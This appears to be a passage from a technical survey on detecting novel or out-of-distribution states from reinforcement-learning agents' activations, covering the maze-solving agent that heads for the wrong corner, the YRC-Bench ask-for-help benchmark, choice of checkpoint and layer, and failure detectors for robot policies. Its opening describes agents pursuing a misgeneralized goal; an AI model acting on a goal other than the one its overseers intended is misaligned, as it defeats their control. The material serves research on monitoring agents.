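*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent known to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with PPO on 100,000 mazes, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese that was always within a 5 × 5 area in the top right corner. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes finds it and sometimes heads for the corner instead. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the agent reached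 the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to where the routes split.

A layer about halfway through this network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By looking at the grids, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activations followed the location of the cheese. To test whether the rest of the network used these channels, they replaced their activations with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely action at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

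They could also steer the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of the 11 channels, to a high value. The agent then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network probably has other features that track the cheese's location.

In another test, Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations for the same maze with and without the cheese. This is close to the comparison that would answer the question about the coin. When they subtracted the difference between the two sets of activations as the agent played, the agent became much less likely to go for the cheese.

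These results show that an agent can represent an object it ignores, so the CoinRun agent may have a coin feature in its network even though it jumps over the coin. The results are weaker evidence that it does have one. The maze agent had to locate the cheese to finish the maze, because the cheese moved around within its corner during training, whereas the CoinRun agent didn't need to locate the coin, which stayed at the end of the level. The maze agent also reached the cheese in most of the test mazes, which it could hardly have done without some information about where the cheese was.

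A later analysis of the maze network shows how information about an object can turn into information about what to do. In the last convolutional layer, several channels correspond to directions of movement. When the total activation in one of them was above 30 and the cheese was in its usual corner, the way to the cheese was almost always up. When the activation was above 30 but the cheese was elsewhere, up was usually the wrong way, yet the agent still went up about 95% of the time. Switching the channel off raised the agent's success rate at finding cheese in the bottom right corner of smaller mazes from 40% to 52% over 1,000 mazes.

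A detector that used only this channel would have trouble detecting the misplaced cheese, because the channel would often take the same high value as in a normal maze where the agent should go up. This would happen even though the network had tracked the cheese's real position a few layers earlier. A detector that used the whole layer might still find an unusual combination of values. None of these interpretability studies fitted a detector, so they show what information was in the network but not whether a novelty score would have detected it.

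### Asking for help in 19 environments

CoinRun might be an unusually hard case, since the coin is small and the agent does not need it in training. The four researchers who ran the CoinRun experiment later built a larger test, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which compares ways for an agent to decide when to hand control to an expert it has not practised with. The benchmark has 19 environments: three MiniGrid tasks, 11 games from Procgen (the collection that includes CoinRun) and five tasks for a simulated robot arm.

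In each environment, an agent called the novice learns one version of the task and is tested on another that the expert can handle. For most of the Procgen games and grid worlds, the test version is only harder or larger. For example, a grid world with a locked door grows from 5 × 5 squares to 8 × 8. The CoinRun test uses harder levels, so it doesn't repeat the misplaced-coin experiment. The robot-arm novices, which learned from 100 demonstrations instead of from reward, are tested on new shapes and colours.

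The detectors need a threshold, but the builder has no test data to choose it with. Danesh and colleagues instead created a similar situation from the training task. They trained a weaker version of the novice, in most environments by halving its training time, and let the full novice act as its expert. They chose the threshold that worked best for this pair. In 14 of the 19 environments, methods that used this procedure did better as a group than those that didn't.

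They scored each method by the return it earned as the penalty for calling the expert increased, using 1,600 test tasks per environment. No method came first in more than three environments. Calling the expert at random, at a rate chosen with the same procedure, beat Deep SVDD in several environments. Random calling was therefore a strong baseline in other settings too, not only in CoinRun with the misplaced coin.

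The benchmark gives little reason to prefer activations to outputs. Output scores did better than Deep SVDD in one environment and worse in two, and the two methods tied in the other 16. Danesh's team tested Deep SVDD with every possible combination of the raw observation, the novice's hidden activations and its action probabilities, so the method had ample opportunity to benefit from the activations.

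Danesh and colleagues also trained helpers on the test conditions, as in the CoinRun experiment, and tried the same combinations of inputs. Helpers given the raw observation did best in 15 of the 19 environments. They take this as a sign that a novice trained only to perform its task doesn't acquire useful information about its own uncertainty in a form that is easy to extract. The raw observation's advantage was clearest in the Procgen games and the robot-arm tasks. In the MiniGrid tasks, where observations are much simpler, the choice of input made little difference.

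The figure of 15 is less impressive than it looks, because four of the seven possible combinations include the raw observation. If the inputs made no difference, one of those four would still come first in about 11 environments, and the chance of 15 or more would be about 4%, treating the environments as independent. The raw observation should also have some advantage, because activations can't contain information about the scene that the observation lacks.

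The helpers also received reward from the test conditions, which no detector does, and learned from it which details of an image matter. A detector fitted only to normal data has to treat every kind of variation as potentially important, including variation in backgrounds and colours. In the CoinRun experiment, the detector that used activations did better than the one that used images, although only the helper with images learned to respond to the coin. The result from the 15 environments therefore does not support fitting Deep SVDD to raw images.

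One of the robot-arm tasks, packing pairs of objects into a box, suggests that detectors can also miss available information. The weakest helper in that task received only the novice's action probabilities and scored 0.83. The best ordinary method, which applied a threshold to scores computed from the same outputs, scored 0.73. The probabilities contained useful information about when to call the expert, but a single score with a fixed threshold couldn't extract all of it. The same could be true of the CoinRun agent's penultimate layer, and probing that layer for the coin would help test this.

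## Detectors from early and late training

If training for reward stopped the CoinRun agent's penultimate layer from representing the coin, that layer in an earlier checkpoint might still respond to it. A network with random weights isn't tuned to any part of the screen, so almost any change to the pixels alters its activations. An early checkpoint could therefore detect a change that doesn't affect the finished agent's activations. But it would also respond to harmless changes, such as a new background, and these responses could hide the response to a small object like the coin.

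Few experiments have compared detectors at different stages of an agent's training. In the small PEOC experiment on CoinRun, the policy's entropy was a better novelty score after the first update than at the end of training.

### Snapshots of an agent in a gridworld

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) give a more detailed record in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DQN-style agents on a grid 12 squares wide and 4 squares high, with a wall between the left and right halves. In training, the agent started at a random position on the left and had to reach a target at a random position on the right. It lost 1 point for each step and earned 100 for reaching the target. The test world was the mirror image, with the agent starting on the right and the target on the left. Sedlmeier's team saved snapshots of the network over 10,000 training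 episodes and ran them in both worlds. They recorded the network's uncertainty about the value of each action it chose, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

The tests covered two networks with bootstrap heads and two with dropout. The bootstrap networks had ten heads, each with a 20% chance of training on any example, and one of these networks also added the output of a fixed random network. One dropout network switched off 5% of its units at a time, and the other learned its dropout rates.

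With bootstrap heads, uncertainty in the training world fell as the agent gained experience, but stayed higher in the mirror world throughout training. The fixed random network widened the gap. With dropout, uncertainty was sometimes higher in the mirror world, especially early on, but later it was higher in the training world, so a detector based on dropout would have scored the familiar world as more novel. Dropout uncertainty in the training world sometimes even rose during training. Sedlmeier and colleagues had expected this of ordinary dropout, whose spread doesn't narrow as data accumulate, but had hoped that learned dropout rates would prevent it.

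So dropout would have worked better with an early snapshot of the agent, but there was no reason to avoid the finished agent when using bootstrap heads. The experiment compares only averages, so it doesn't show how well either method would have worked as a detector. Suppose the average uncertainty is 1 in the training world and 2 in the mirror world, and scores in both worlds are Gaussian with the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the AUROC is almost 1. If it is 5, the AUROC is only 0.56.

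The mirror world is also an easy test. The network's input is three grids, which mark the positions of the agent, the target and the walls. The left half of the target grid was empty throughout training, so any target there is new. A weight's update is proportional to its input, so the weights from those squares never changed, unless the training method also shrank unused weights. At every stage of training, a target on the left therefore fed into the first hidden layer through weights that were still random.

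A detector using hidden activations might have found the mirror world for the same reason, but Sedlmeier and colleagues measured only the uncertainty of the output. No published study seems to have fitted a detector to the hidden activations of one reward-trained agent at several checkpoints and compared the results.

### Longer training outside reinforcement learning

Supervised networks learn from labelled examples instead of reward, so results from them are only indirect evidence about agents. One advantage of studying them is that their training data stay the same from the first checkpoint to the last.

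Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, trained three language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) to classify text. They saved checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps and tested four detectors on them. Two detectors used the classifier's outputs, and two used hidden activations. One of the activation detectors measured the Mahalanobis distance in the last hidden layer. The other, TRUSTED, averaged the activations of all the layers and measured how central the result was among the training examples.

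Longer training worsened detection for every combination of model and detector except the Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa. False alarm rates worsened more than AUROCs. The classifiers converged after about 3,000 steps, and their validation loss didn't rise afterwards, so a builder relying on the usual check for overfitting would not have known to stop.

These models had learned from large amounts of general text before Colombo's team trained them to classify. Their earliest checkpoints therefore still had rich features that further training could erode. Most reinforcement learning agents start from random weights, so their early checkpoints lack such features.

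Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, report a similar pattern in segmentation networks, which assign a category to every pixel of a driving scene. Detection performance varied greatly between epochs (passes through the training data) and tended to peak before the networks fully converged. They mention this peak only in passing, without figures, and used fully converged networks to keep their comparisons fair. Their networks had also been trained beforehand on a large collection of images.

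They blame the later decline on overconfidence. *Unleashing Mask* (2023), which found that a classifier's energy score worked best partway through training, suggests instead that networks tend to learn typical examples first and memorise unusual ones later, and that this memorising may harm detection. The difference matters for detectors that use activations, because the hidden layers could remain as useful as before if only the outputs became overconfident. The results for text classifiers are evidence against this, because detectors based on hidden activations declined too.

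More recent work on generative models, which learn to describe normal data without labels, gives mixed results. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with immature Models*, trained the model GLOW on several sets of small images. Their novelty score compares how much one training step on a new image would change the weights in each layer with the usual change for normal images. The table shows some of their results for single images. SVHN contains house numbers, CelebA faces, CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles, GTSRB traffic signs, and ImageNet32 photographs of many subjects.

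| Training images | OOD images | Early epoch | AUROC at early epoch | AUROC after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CelebA | 10 | 0.985 | 0.938 |
| SVHN | ImageNet32 | 10 | 0.983 | 0.909 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 50 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 100 | 0.719 | 0.680 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 100 | 0.589 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet32 | SVHN | 40 | 0.895 | 0.999 |

Early models often did as well as the finished one or better, most clearly when the training images were simple. Montazeran and Köthe suggest that their score depends mainly on colours and textures, which the model learns first. But in the last two rows, stopping early made the results much worse. The early epoch was one of ten candidates, from the 1st to the 150th, and it differs between training sets. If test results guided the choice, the comparison is between the best of ten early models and a single finished one. Someone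 building a detector without OOD examples couldn't choose an epoch that way.

*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) found the opposite with a diffusion model that estimates how likely an input is, to warn when a scientific prediction may be wrong. The estimates became more closely related to the actual errors as training went from 100 to 500 epochs. The median log-likelihood of the training data stayed close to zero for the first 150 epochs, which suggests that the model had not yet learned much about the data. A checkpoint can evidently be too early to be useful, but its epoch number alone is a poor guide to whether it is, since 500 epochs on this small dataset came to only about 8,000 updates.

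*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 fully trained image classifiers that had the same architecture and training images but different training methods. Average detection improved with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the standard model's level, and then declined slightly. The correlations were weak, at 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Most of the less accurate classifiers had been trained to resist adversarial inputs, and the most accurate ones had used newer training methods, so the results are only weak evidence of how training one network for longer affects detection.

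A builder could use many checkpoints instead of choosing one. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a method that checks how often a classifier's earlier checkpoints disagree with its final answer, giving little weight to the start of training. Disagreement lasts longer for inputs that the classifier gets wrong than for those it gets right. The method is designed to predict errors, and whether it can reliably detect OOD inputs remains open. Disagreement would be harder to interpret in an agent, since two checkpoints may choose different actions because the policy has improved or because both actions are equally good.

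### How an agent's features change during training

Unlike a classifier, an agent trains on targets that change as it learns. In temporal-difference learning, which DQN uses, the network adjusts its value estimate for a state towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Early in training, the estimate for the next state is mostly wrong.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors this method corrects first. They began with a simplified case in which the policy is fixed and every state has its own separately stored value. The error in the estimates can then be written as a sum of patterns across the states. Each pattern has a number λ, which is 1 if the pattern is the same in every state and negative if it tends to change sign from one step to the next. After training for time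 t, the remaining error in pattern i is

eᵢ(t) = eᵢ(0) · exp(−(1 − γλᵢ)t).

When γ is 0.99, an error shared by every state shrinks at a rate of 0.01 and takes about 69 units of time to halve. An error that flips sign at every step, with λ at −1, shrinks at a rate of 1.99 and halves in about 0.35 units of time. The estimates therefore capture abrupt differences between successive states long before the general level. If the agent trained on complete returns instead, all the errors would shrink at the same rate.

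Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting abrupt differences early in training pushes a neural network to treat each state separately. To test this, they measured how much one training step on a single state changed the value estimates for other states, and repeated this for many states. In a newly initialised DQN, a step on one state changed the estimates for many others in similar ways. In Atari games with frequent rewards, later checkpoints behaved more like a lookup table, in which an update changes only one entry. Agents trained without any reward didn't develop this pattern.

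Policies seem to be less affected. Early in training on Procgen games with ten training levels, a value network that shared no layers with the policy behaved most like a lookup table, and the policy networks behaved least like one. The policy networks became more like lookup tables than the value network only later, if at all. The best checkpoint might therefore differ between separate policy and value networks.

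The connection with activations is easiest to see in the output layer. If the value estimate is V(s) = w · f(s), where f(s) is the vector of penultimate activations, then a training step on state s′ that adjusts only the weights w changes the estimate for s by

αδ f(s) · f(s′),

where α is the step size and δ is the error at s′. If the update barely affects s, the two activation vectors must be nearly at right angles. Treating states separately could therefore help a detector, because a new state may activate units that familiar states rarely use. It could also make detection harder by spreading the familiar states over more directions, so that the builder needs more reference states to estimate their covariance.

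Another change is capacity loss, a decline in the network's ability to learn new targets. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) loaded checkpoints from three types of value-based agent and trained each for 50,000 steps to reproduce the outputs of a random network. In most Atari games, later checkpoints did modestly worse. This doesn't necessarily affect a detector, because a frozen checkpoint isn't trained further.

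The feature rank is more relevant because it describes the activations themselves. It is roughly the number of directions in which activations in the penultimate layer vary meaningfully. Lyle and colleagues found that it declined consistently only in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong, where rewards are frequent, the rank was higher.

PPO agents also lose rank. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) measured rank as the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the policy's penultimate layer. If four directions account for 80%, 15%, 4.5% and 0.5% of the variation, for example, the rank is 3. The rank eventually fell in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight tests on simulated robots. Making more passes over each batch of data sped up the decline.

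A lower rank in normal play doesn't necessarily make novelty harder to detect. Detection depends on whether training compresses new states as much as familiar ones, and the rank in normal play doesn't measure that. Suppose a layer has a single activation with a variance of 4 in normal play, and a new state lies 4 units from the mean. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 16/4 = 4. If training reduces the variance to 1 and the new state's deviation to 3, the squared distance rises to 9. If training instead reduces the deviation to 1, the squared distance falls to 1. The same reasoning applies to neural collapse, in which a classifier's activations for each class shrink towards a single point.

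In the extreme case, the network stops responding to its input. Performance collapsed in three of the six Atari games that Moalla and colleagues studied. In the collapsed policies, every unit in the penultimate layer was inactive, so the output depended only on constant bias terms and was nearly the same for every state. Policy entropy was high everywhere, so a PEOC detector would have classified familiar states as novel. Any score based on the inactive layer would have been the same for all these states.

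In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up an object and plotted the activations of a 64-unit layer at several stages of training. When the object was always in the same place, the activations for states with similar rewards moved closer together between episodes 5,000 and 10,000, around the time the agent began to succeed. When the object's position varied, the activations of an agent that learned from camera images had collapsed to a single point by episode 5,000, and that agent never learned the task.

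Neither early nor late checkpoints are therefore guaranteed to have responsive features. A builder can rule out collapsed networks by checking how many units are active in normal play and how much their activations vary. However, these checks can't identify which of several healthy checkpoints will best detect a particular change.

### Separating the checkpoint from its states

Comparing checkpoints fairly is harder with an agent than with a classifier, because the states an agent visits also change during training. If a researcher fits a separate detector to the states each checkpoint visits, both the features and the reference states differ between checkpoints. An early Pong agent loses most points quickly, so its reference states include few long rallies. A detector fitted to them may flag long rallies as novel, even if the early network's features are good.

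The following invented AUROCs show how this can reverse a conclusion. All four detectors face the same test states.

| | Reference states from the early agent | Reference states from the finished agent |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the early checkpoint | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Features of the finished agent | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The finished agent's features are better than the early checkpoint's by 0.05 with either set of reference states. When each agent supplies its own reference states, the early checkpoint's detector scores higher (0.80 against 0.75), but only because its reference states are more useful. Comparing those two scores alone would wrongly suggest that the early checkpoint has better features.

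To separate the two, a researcher can run every checkpoint on one fixed set of observations. This is possible because activations depend only on the network and its input. An early network can process frames that the finished agent collected without choosing a single action. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record normal games with one policy and divide them, by whole games, into reference, calibration and test sets.
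2. Record OOD states once, using the same policy.
3. Run each checkpoint on all of these observations and save the activations of the same layer.
4. Fit a separate detector to each checkpoint's activations and compare their AUROCs on the same test states.

The finished agent is the natural choice for collecting states, since it is the one people will use. Its states may suit its own features, however, so repeating the comparison with states from an early agent is a useful check. If the detector groups states by action, the groups need to be the same at every checkpoint. Otherwise, an early policy that acts almost at random would group the same frames differently. Using the finished agent's recorded actions for every checkpoint avoids this, as does fitting a single group. The number of PCA dimensions also matters, because 50 may capture nearly all the variation at one checkpoint and much less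 at another.

In the gridworld experiment, each snapshot played its own test episodes instead of being tested on a fixed set of states, and uncertainty was measured for the actions it chose. An early agent may wander around the grid, while a trained one in the mirror world may head for the side where the target used to be. The reversal with dropout could therefore come partly from changes in the states and actions, not only in the network. Similarly, Moalla and colleagues measured feature rank on the states each policy visited, so a fall in rank may be partly due to the agent seeing less varied states. Their test of capacity loss avoids this problem because it used fixed data.

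McInroe and colleagues came closer to the right design. They collected three successful episodes and plotted their networks' activations for the states in those episodes, apparently using the same episodes for every snapshot. They also plotted trained networks' activations for randomly generated inputs, but they didn't compute a novelty score or compare one across snapshots.

A fixed set of observations also lets researchers compare networks with different training histories. In their work on temporal-difference learning, Lyle and colleagues trained networks from scratch to imitate finished agents. The copies responded more consistently than the originals to slightly altered Atari screens, and copies of PPO agents did better on new levels in several Procgen games. A copy has almost the same policy as the original but never trained on the original's early, inaccurate targets. If detectors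 fitted to the two networks gave different results on the same observations, the cause would probably be how each network learned its features.

### Refitting a detector during training

Sometimes a detector has to work while the agent is still learning, for example to keep faulty sensor readings out of the agent's training data. The builder then can't fit the detector to a single checkpoint, because the network changes with every update. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) instead refitted their Mahalanobis detectors on a moving window of recent states.

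For each action, the window holds m batches of N states. Each completed batch replaces the oldest one, and the detector then recomputes the mean and covariance. With m = 5 and N = 1,000, each estimate uses 5,000 states, a fifth of them new. A longer window gives a less noisy covariance matrix, but the features it describes may be out of date. If the window stores activations, it also mixes the outputs of several versions of the network. Storing observations instead and running them through the current network avoids this but takes more computation, and the states still come from several policies.

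The PCA directions change less often, every few hundred training iterations. Zhang's team compare this to the periodically refreshed copy of the network that keeps DQN's targets steady. They also add a second detector, fitted to the states the first one has rejected. If the first detector rejects a new state and the second finds that it resembles the earlier rejected states, the system treats it as abnormal. If the two detectors give conflicting results, the system decides at random.

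Zhang and colleagues gave the agent clean data for the first half of training and switched on detection only after that. They then ran eight copies of an Atari game in parallel and corrupted the observations in four of them. The agent didn't train on any stretch of play in which a detector flagged at least half the states. Removing corrupted data reduced the damage to the agent's performance.

For finished agents, the robust Mahalanobis distance usually matched or beat the alternatives, but during training, a simpler distance that scales each activation separately and ignores correlations sometimes did as well or better. The plain Mahalanobis distance also beat the robust version in some cases. Zhang and colleagues suspect that covariance estimates are too noisy while the agent is learning. The robust version was also at a disadvantage because it used 50 PCA dimensions to save time, while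 the other methods used all 512 activations. These results can't show which stage of training gives the best features, because the features, reference states and test states all changed together.

Refitting a detector on the states it has accepted also makes it reject more normal states. Suppose a single activation follows a Gaussian distribution and the detector rejects the most extreme 5% of normal states. The remaining states have only 76% of the original variance, so after refitting to them, the same rule rejects 8.8% of normal states, and about 11% after another refit. The second detector may correct some of these mistakes. On Breakout, it clearly improved the plain Mahalanobis detector but made little difference to the robust one.

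To improve, a learning agent also has to train on some of the states that look most abnormal. When it first reaches a new part of a game, the states there are far from anything in the window. If the detector removes them, the agent learns nothing from them and they never enter the window, so the detector will flag them again next time.

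## Detectors from early and late layers

After choosing a checkpoint, the builder of a detector has to choose a layer. The procedure for comparing checkpoints on a fixed set of observations also works for layers, but no published study seems to have used it this way on an agent trained for reward. Most detectors that use an agent's activations take them from the penultimate layer. The evidence on other layers comes from measures of similarity between layers, from robots that learned by imitation, and from image classifiers.

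### What each layer encodes

In the Pong network, the first layer's patches are just large enough to show an edge or a change in brightness. The second layer's patches are larger and might contain the end of a paddle. Only the third layer can relate objects that are far apart, and training favours the relations that help the agent earn reward.

A small change therefore spreads as it passes through the network. Changing one pixel can affect at most 64 of the 6,400 activations in the first layer (1%), 288 of the 2,592 in the second (11%) and all 256 in the third. In a large early layer, normal variation in the other activations can hide the change. Suppose the activations are Gaussian with a known covariance, and a new object adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance in both the first and third layers. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate would flag the object about 98% of the time using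 the third layer and about 22% of the time using the first.

The penultimate layer is also convenient because its covariance matrix has 32,896 distinct entries, compared with about 20 million for the first layer. Averaging each filter's activations over the whole screen shrinks an early layer, leaving 16 numbers for the first layer of the Pong network. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found this the best of several ways to shrink the layers of image classifiers. But averaging discards position, which is a serious drawback for agents. A coin raises the average by about the same amount wherever it is on the screen, so a detector that uses these averages could easily miss a misplaced coin.

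There is also a mathematical reason to use the penultimate layer. In *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024) proved that if a network's confidence approaches 1 as an input value grows without limit, at least one penultimate activation must also grow without limit. The output layer's weights are fixed, so the logits can diverge only if the activations do. Their method subtracts a threshold from each activation, sets negative results to zero and takes the length of the resulting vector. With a threshold of 5, activations of 2, 8 and 9 become 0, 3 and 4, which gives a length of 5. They add this length to an existing novelty score, using normal data to set the threshold and the weight of the new term.

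The method greatly improved detection in tests that multiplied one value in a table of data by as much as 1,000. A faulty robot sensor might produce such a value, but a game screen can't, because pixels have a maximum brightness. The extra term also misses states that produce unusually little activity. The proof doesn't show that other layers are less informative.

### How similar a DQN's layers are

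Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two layers treat the same states as similar. For each layer, one computes the similarity between every pair of states, and CKA compares the two resulting tables. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives the linear version as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y contain the two layers' activations, with one row per state and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's mean. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and according to *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), it equals 1 only if X and Y are proportional.

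Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, applied CKA to a six-layer DQN. The agent moves a simple shape, such as a heart, towards the appropriate corner of an image. On 5,000 examples, the first three layers were nearly identical (CKA close to 1), and the fourth began to diverge. The last two layers (penultimate and output) had a CKA close to 0 with the earlier layers and were only slightly similar to each other.

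Champion and colleagues also compared the DQN with a variational autoencoder that had learned to reconstruct the images without any reward. The autoencoder's layers were generally similar to the DQN's early layers and very different from its last two. The researchers conclude that the DQN learns general features in its early layers and highly specialised ones in its final layers.

The comparison with the autoencoder supports that conclusion, but the experiment covers one task with very simple images. Part of the drop in CKA may also come from the type of layer, since a DQN usually switches from convolutional to fully connected layers near the end. Champion's team avoids comparing CKA values for two convolutional layers with those for a convolutional and a fully connected layer.

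CKA is also a poor guide to how well a detector will work. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change CKA, but rescaling them by different amounts does. None of these changes affects the Mahalanobis distance. In the earlier example, a layer has two uncorrelated activations, x and y, with variances of 4 and 0.25. If another layer outputs x/4 and 4y, the CKA between the layers is only 0.12, yet every state has the same Mahalanobis distance in both. If the other layer outputs only x, the CKA is 0.998, but the point (0, 1.5) scores 0 there instead of 9. The DQN's penultimate layer could therefore still be a good place to detect novelty, and its first three layers might not be interchangeable.

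### Policy features and value features

When the policy and value estimate have separate networks, a detector can use the penultimate layer of either one. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what each network encodes using mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. The table compares the information in separate PPO networks with that in a shared network on Procgen games.

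| What the features reveal | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The same work illustrates the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. An ideal policy network needs only two internal states, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject. But the value network has to track how many parts are left, because that determines how much reward the agent can still earn.

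If a part arrives with a shape that never occurred in training, a policy network compressed to two states would map it to one of them, and no detector could distinguish the result from normal play. The value network might also miss the new shape, but it could respond to a line with more parts than any in training. Real networks compress less, and the policy networks that Garcin's team trained still carried some information about the level.

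These results suggest using the value network to detect new levels, though this would probably cause more false alarms when a new level is harmless. The value network also looks more promising for a detector that follows activations from one step to the next, because its features contain much more information about whether two states are consecutive. For detecting a stuck actuator, the policy network may be better, because its features contain more information about which action the agent took. These are inferences, because Garcin and colleagues measured information during normal training levels and did not test any detectors.

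### Layer comparisons in robot policies

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They build on networks pretrained on images and text, and the ones discussed below learned their tasks from demonstrations. Their early and late layers may therefore differ from each other less, or in other ways, than the layers of an agent trained from random weights with reinforcement learning.

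Researchers have chosen various layers for VLA detectors. *SAFE* (2025) uses the last layer before the output, while *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses layer 20 of OpenVLA, a VLA with 32 layers. This second method breaks activations down into features and names those that track a concept. Between 15 and 31 names for decisions remained accurate in the trained network when the robot started from new positions, compared with none in a copy with untrained weights. A middle layer's usefulness for this method evidently depends on training, although naming features is different from detecting novelty.

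In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate failure detector on each layer of OpenVLA, using simulated tasks in which the robot succeeded 51% of the time. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left unflagged. Layers 20 to 31 generally did better than early ones, but the good layers were within about three percentage points of each other. Averaging the activations of all layers matched or beat the best single layer, with 85.2% on tasks the detector had trained on and 83.4% on new ones.

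This detector learned from runs labelled as successes or failures, so the comparison shows which layers make information about failure easiest to extract. A score fitted only to normal states might rank the layers differently. The Mahalanobis distance, which used successful runs to define normal, reached 67.0% on the same tasks and 51.3% on new tasks, where guessing would give 50%. Having examples of failure seems to matter far more than which of the later layers is used.

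Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, chose a much earlier layer in another VLA, π0.5. They trained a linear probe to estimate what fraction of a task remains. If a task normally takes 100 steps, 40% should remain after step 60. If the probe estimates 70%, the score is the difference, 0.3, and a high score suggests that the robot has stalled. They used layer 0 of the language network because progress was easy to decode there, and did not compare detection across layers. Layer 0 is early only within the language network, since the images have already passed through an entire vision network.

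Bhardwaj's team tested the detector with noise, colour shifts, blur and objects blocking the view. On tasks held out from detector training, it had an AUROC of 0.85 for whole episodes, compared with 0.72 for the Mahalanobis distance. For single decisions, the Mahalanobis distance was slightly better, at 0.86 compared with 0.83. Elapsed time may explain part of the whole-episode result. Once a run exceeds its expected length, the score keeps rising even if the probe's output indicates that the task is complete, so a simple timer would catch some of the same failures.

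Layer 0 was a poor place to detect a changed instruction, because the probe's estimates hardly changed when the researchers replaced "pear" with "apple" and kept the same images. In their notation, layer 0 comes before the first step that combines the images with the instruction. A probe retrained at layer 10 with swapped instructions responded to the change, but it tracked normal progress much less accurately, partly because its training labels were rough. In one test, the policy itself ignored a swapped word in all ten episodes and reached for the original fruit.

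### Conflicting results from image classifiers

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that intermediate layers often detect out-of-distribution inputs better than the output does. They trained a convolutional network, ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and computed an energy score from each layer's activations, treating them as logits. Late layers tended to be best at detecting pictures of new subjects, while early layers did well on familiar subjects with noise, blur or other corruption. Using the best hidden layer for each test set raised the average AUROC from 0.88 to 0.90 for subjects similar to the training classes and from 0.91 to 0.96 for very different ones.

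In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested seven pretrained image models and found little benefit from any single intermediate layer. Most did best at the final layer, and the gains in the exceptions were small and inconsistent.

The two teams selected layers differently. Guglielmo and Masana chose the best layer for each set of OOD images after seeing the results. They also chose the direction of the score afterwards, because some layers gave OOD images lower energy than normal ones. Reversing the score turns an AUROC of 0.08 into 0.92. Neither choice is possible without OOD examples, so Guglielmo and Masana's best-layer figures are an upper limit on what choosing a layer could achieve with this score when a detector is built without them.

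The method used by Meza De la Jara and colleagues probably underestimates how useful early layers are for detection. They passed each intermediate layer's activations through the network's final classifier or projection, which had been trained only on final-layer features. An early layer may therefore score poorly either because its features are uninformative or because the classifier or projection wasn't trained to use them. Fitting a separate Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector to each layer would avoid this problem.

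The two studies also tested different shifts. Meza De la Jara's team used OOD images of new plants, animals, scenes and textures, and Guglielmo and Masana also found late layers strongest for these shifts. Meza De la Jara's team did not test the corruptions that favoured early layers. The two studies' findings on new subjects therefore conflict much less than their headline results suggest.

Architecture and training probably also matter. In CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, distant layers differed more from each other than they did in networks trained on class labels, and their predictions agreed more consistently. This made it useful to combine CLIP's intermediate layers. Other models trained on images and text lacked this advantage, so the training method alone doesn't explain it.

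The findings on corruptions suggest trying an early layer to detect sensor noise or blur in an agent's observations. They are less useful for detecting a misplaced coin, where the objects are familiar but their arrangement is new. An early layer may respond to the coin without relating it to the missing wall. A late layer can relate the two, but it may no longer encode the coin.

### Detecting a shift and performing well under it

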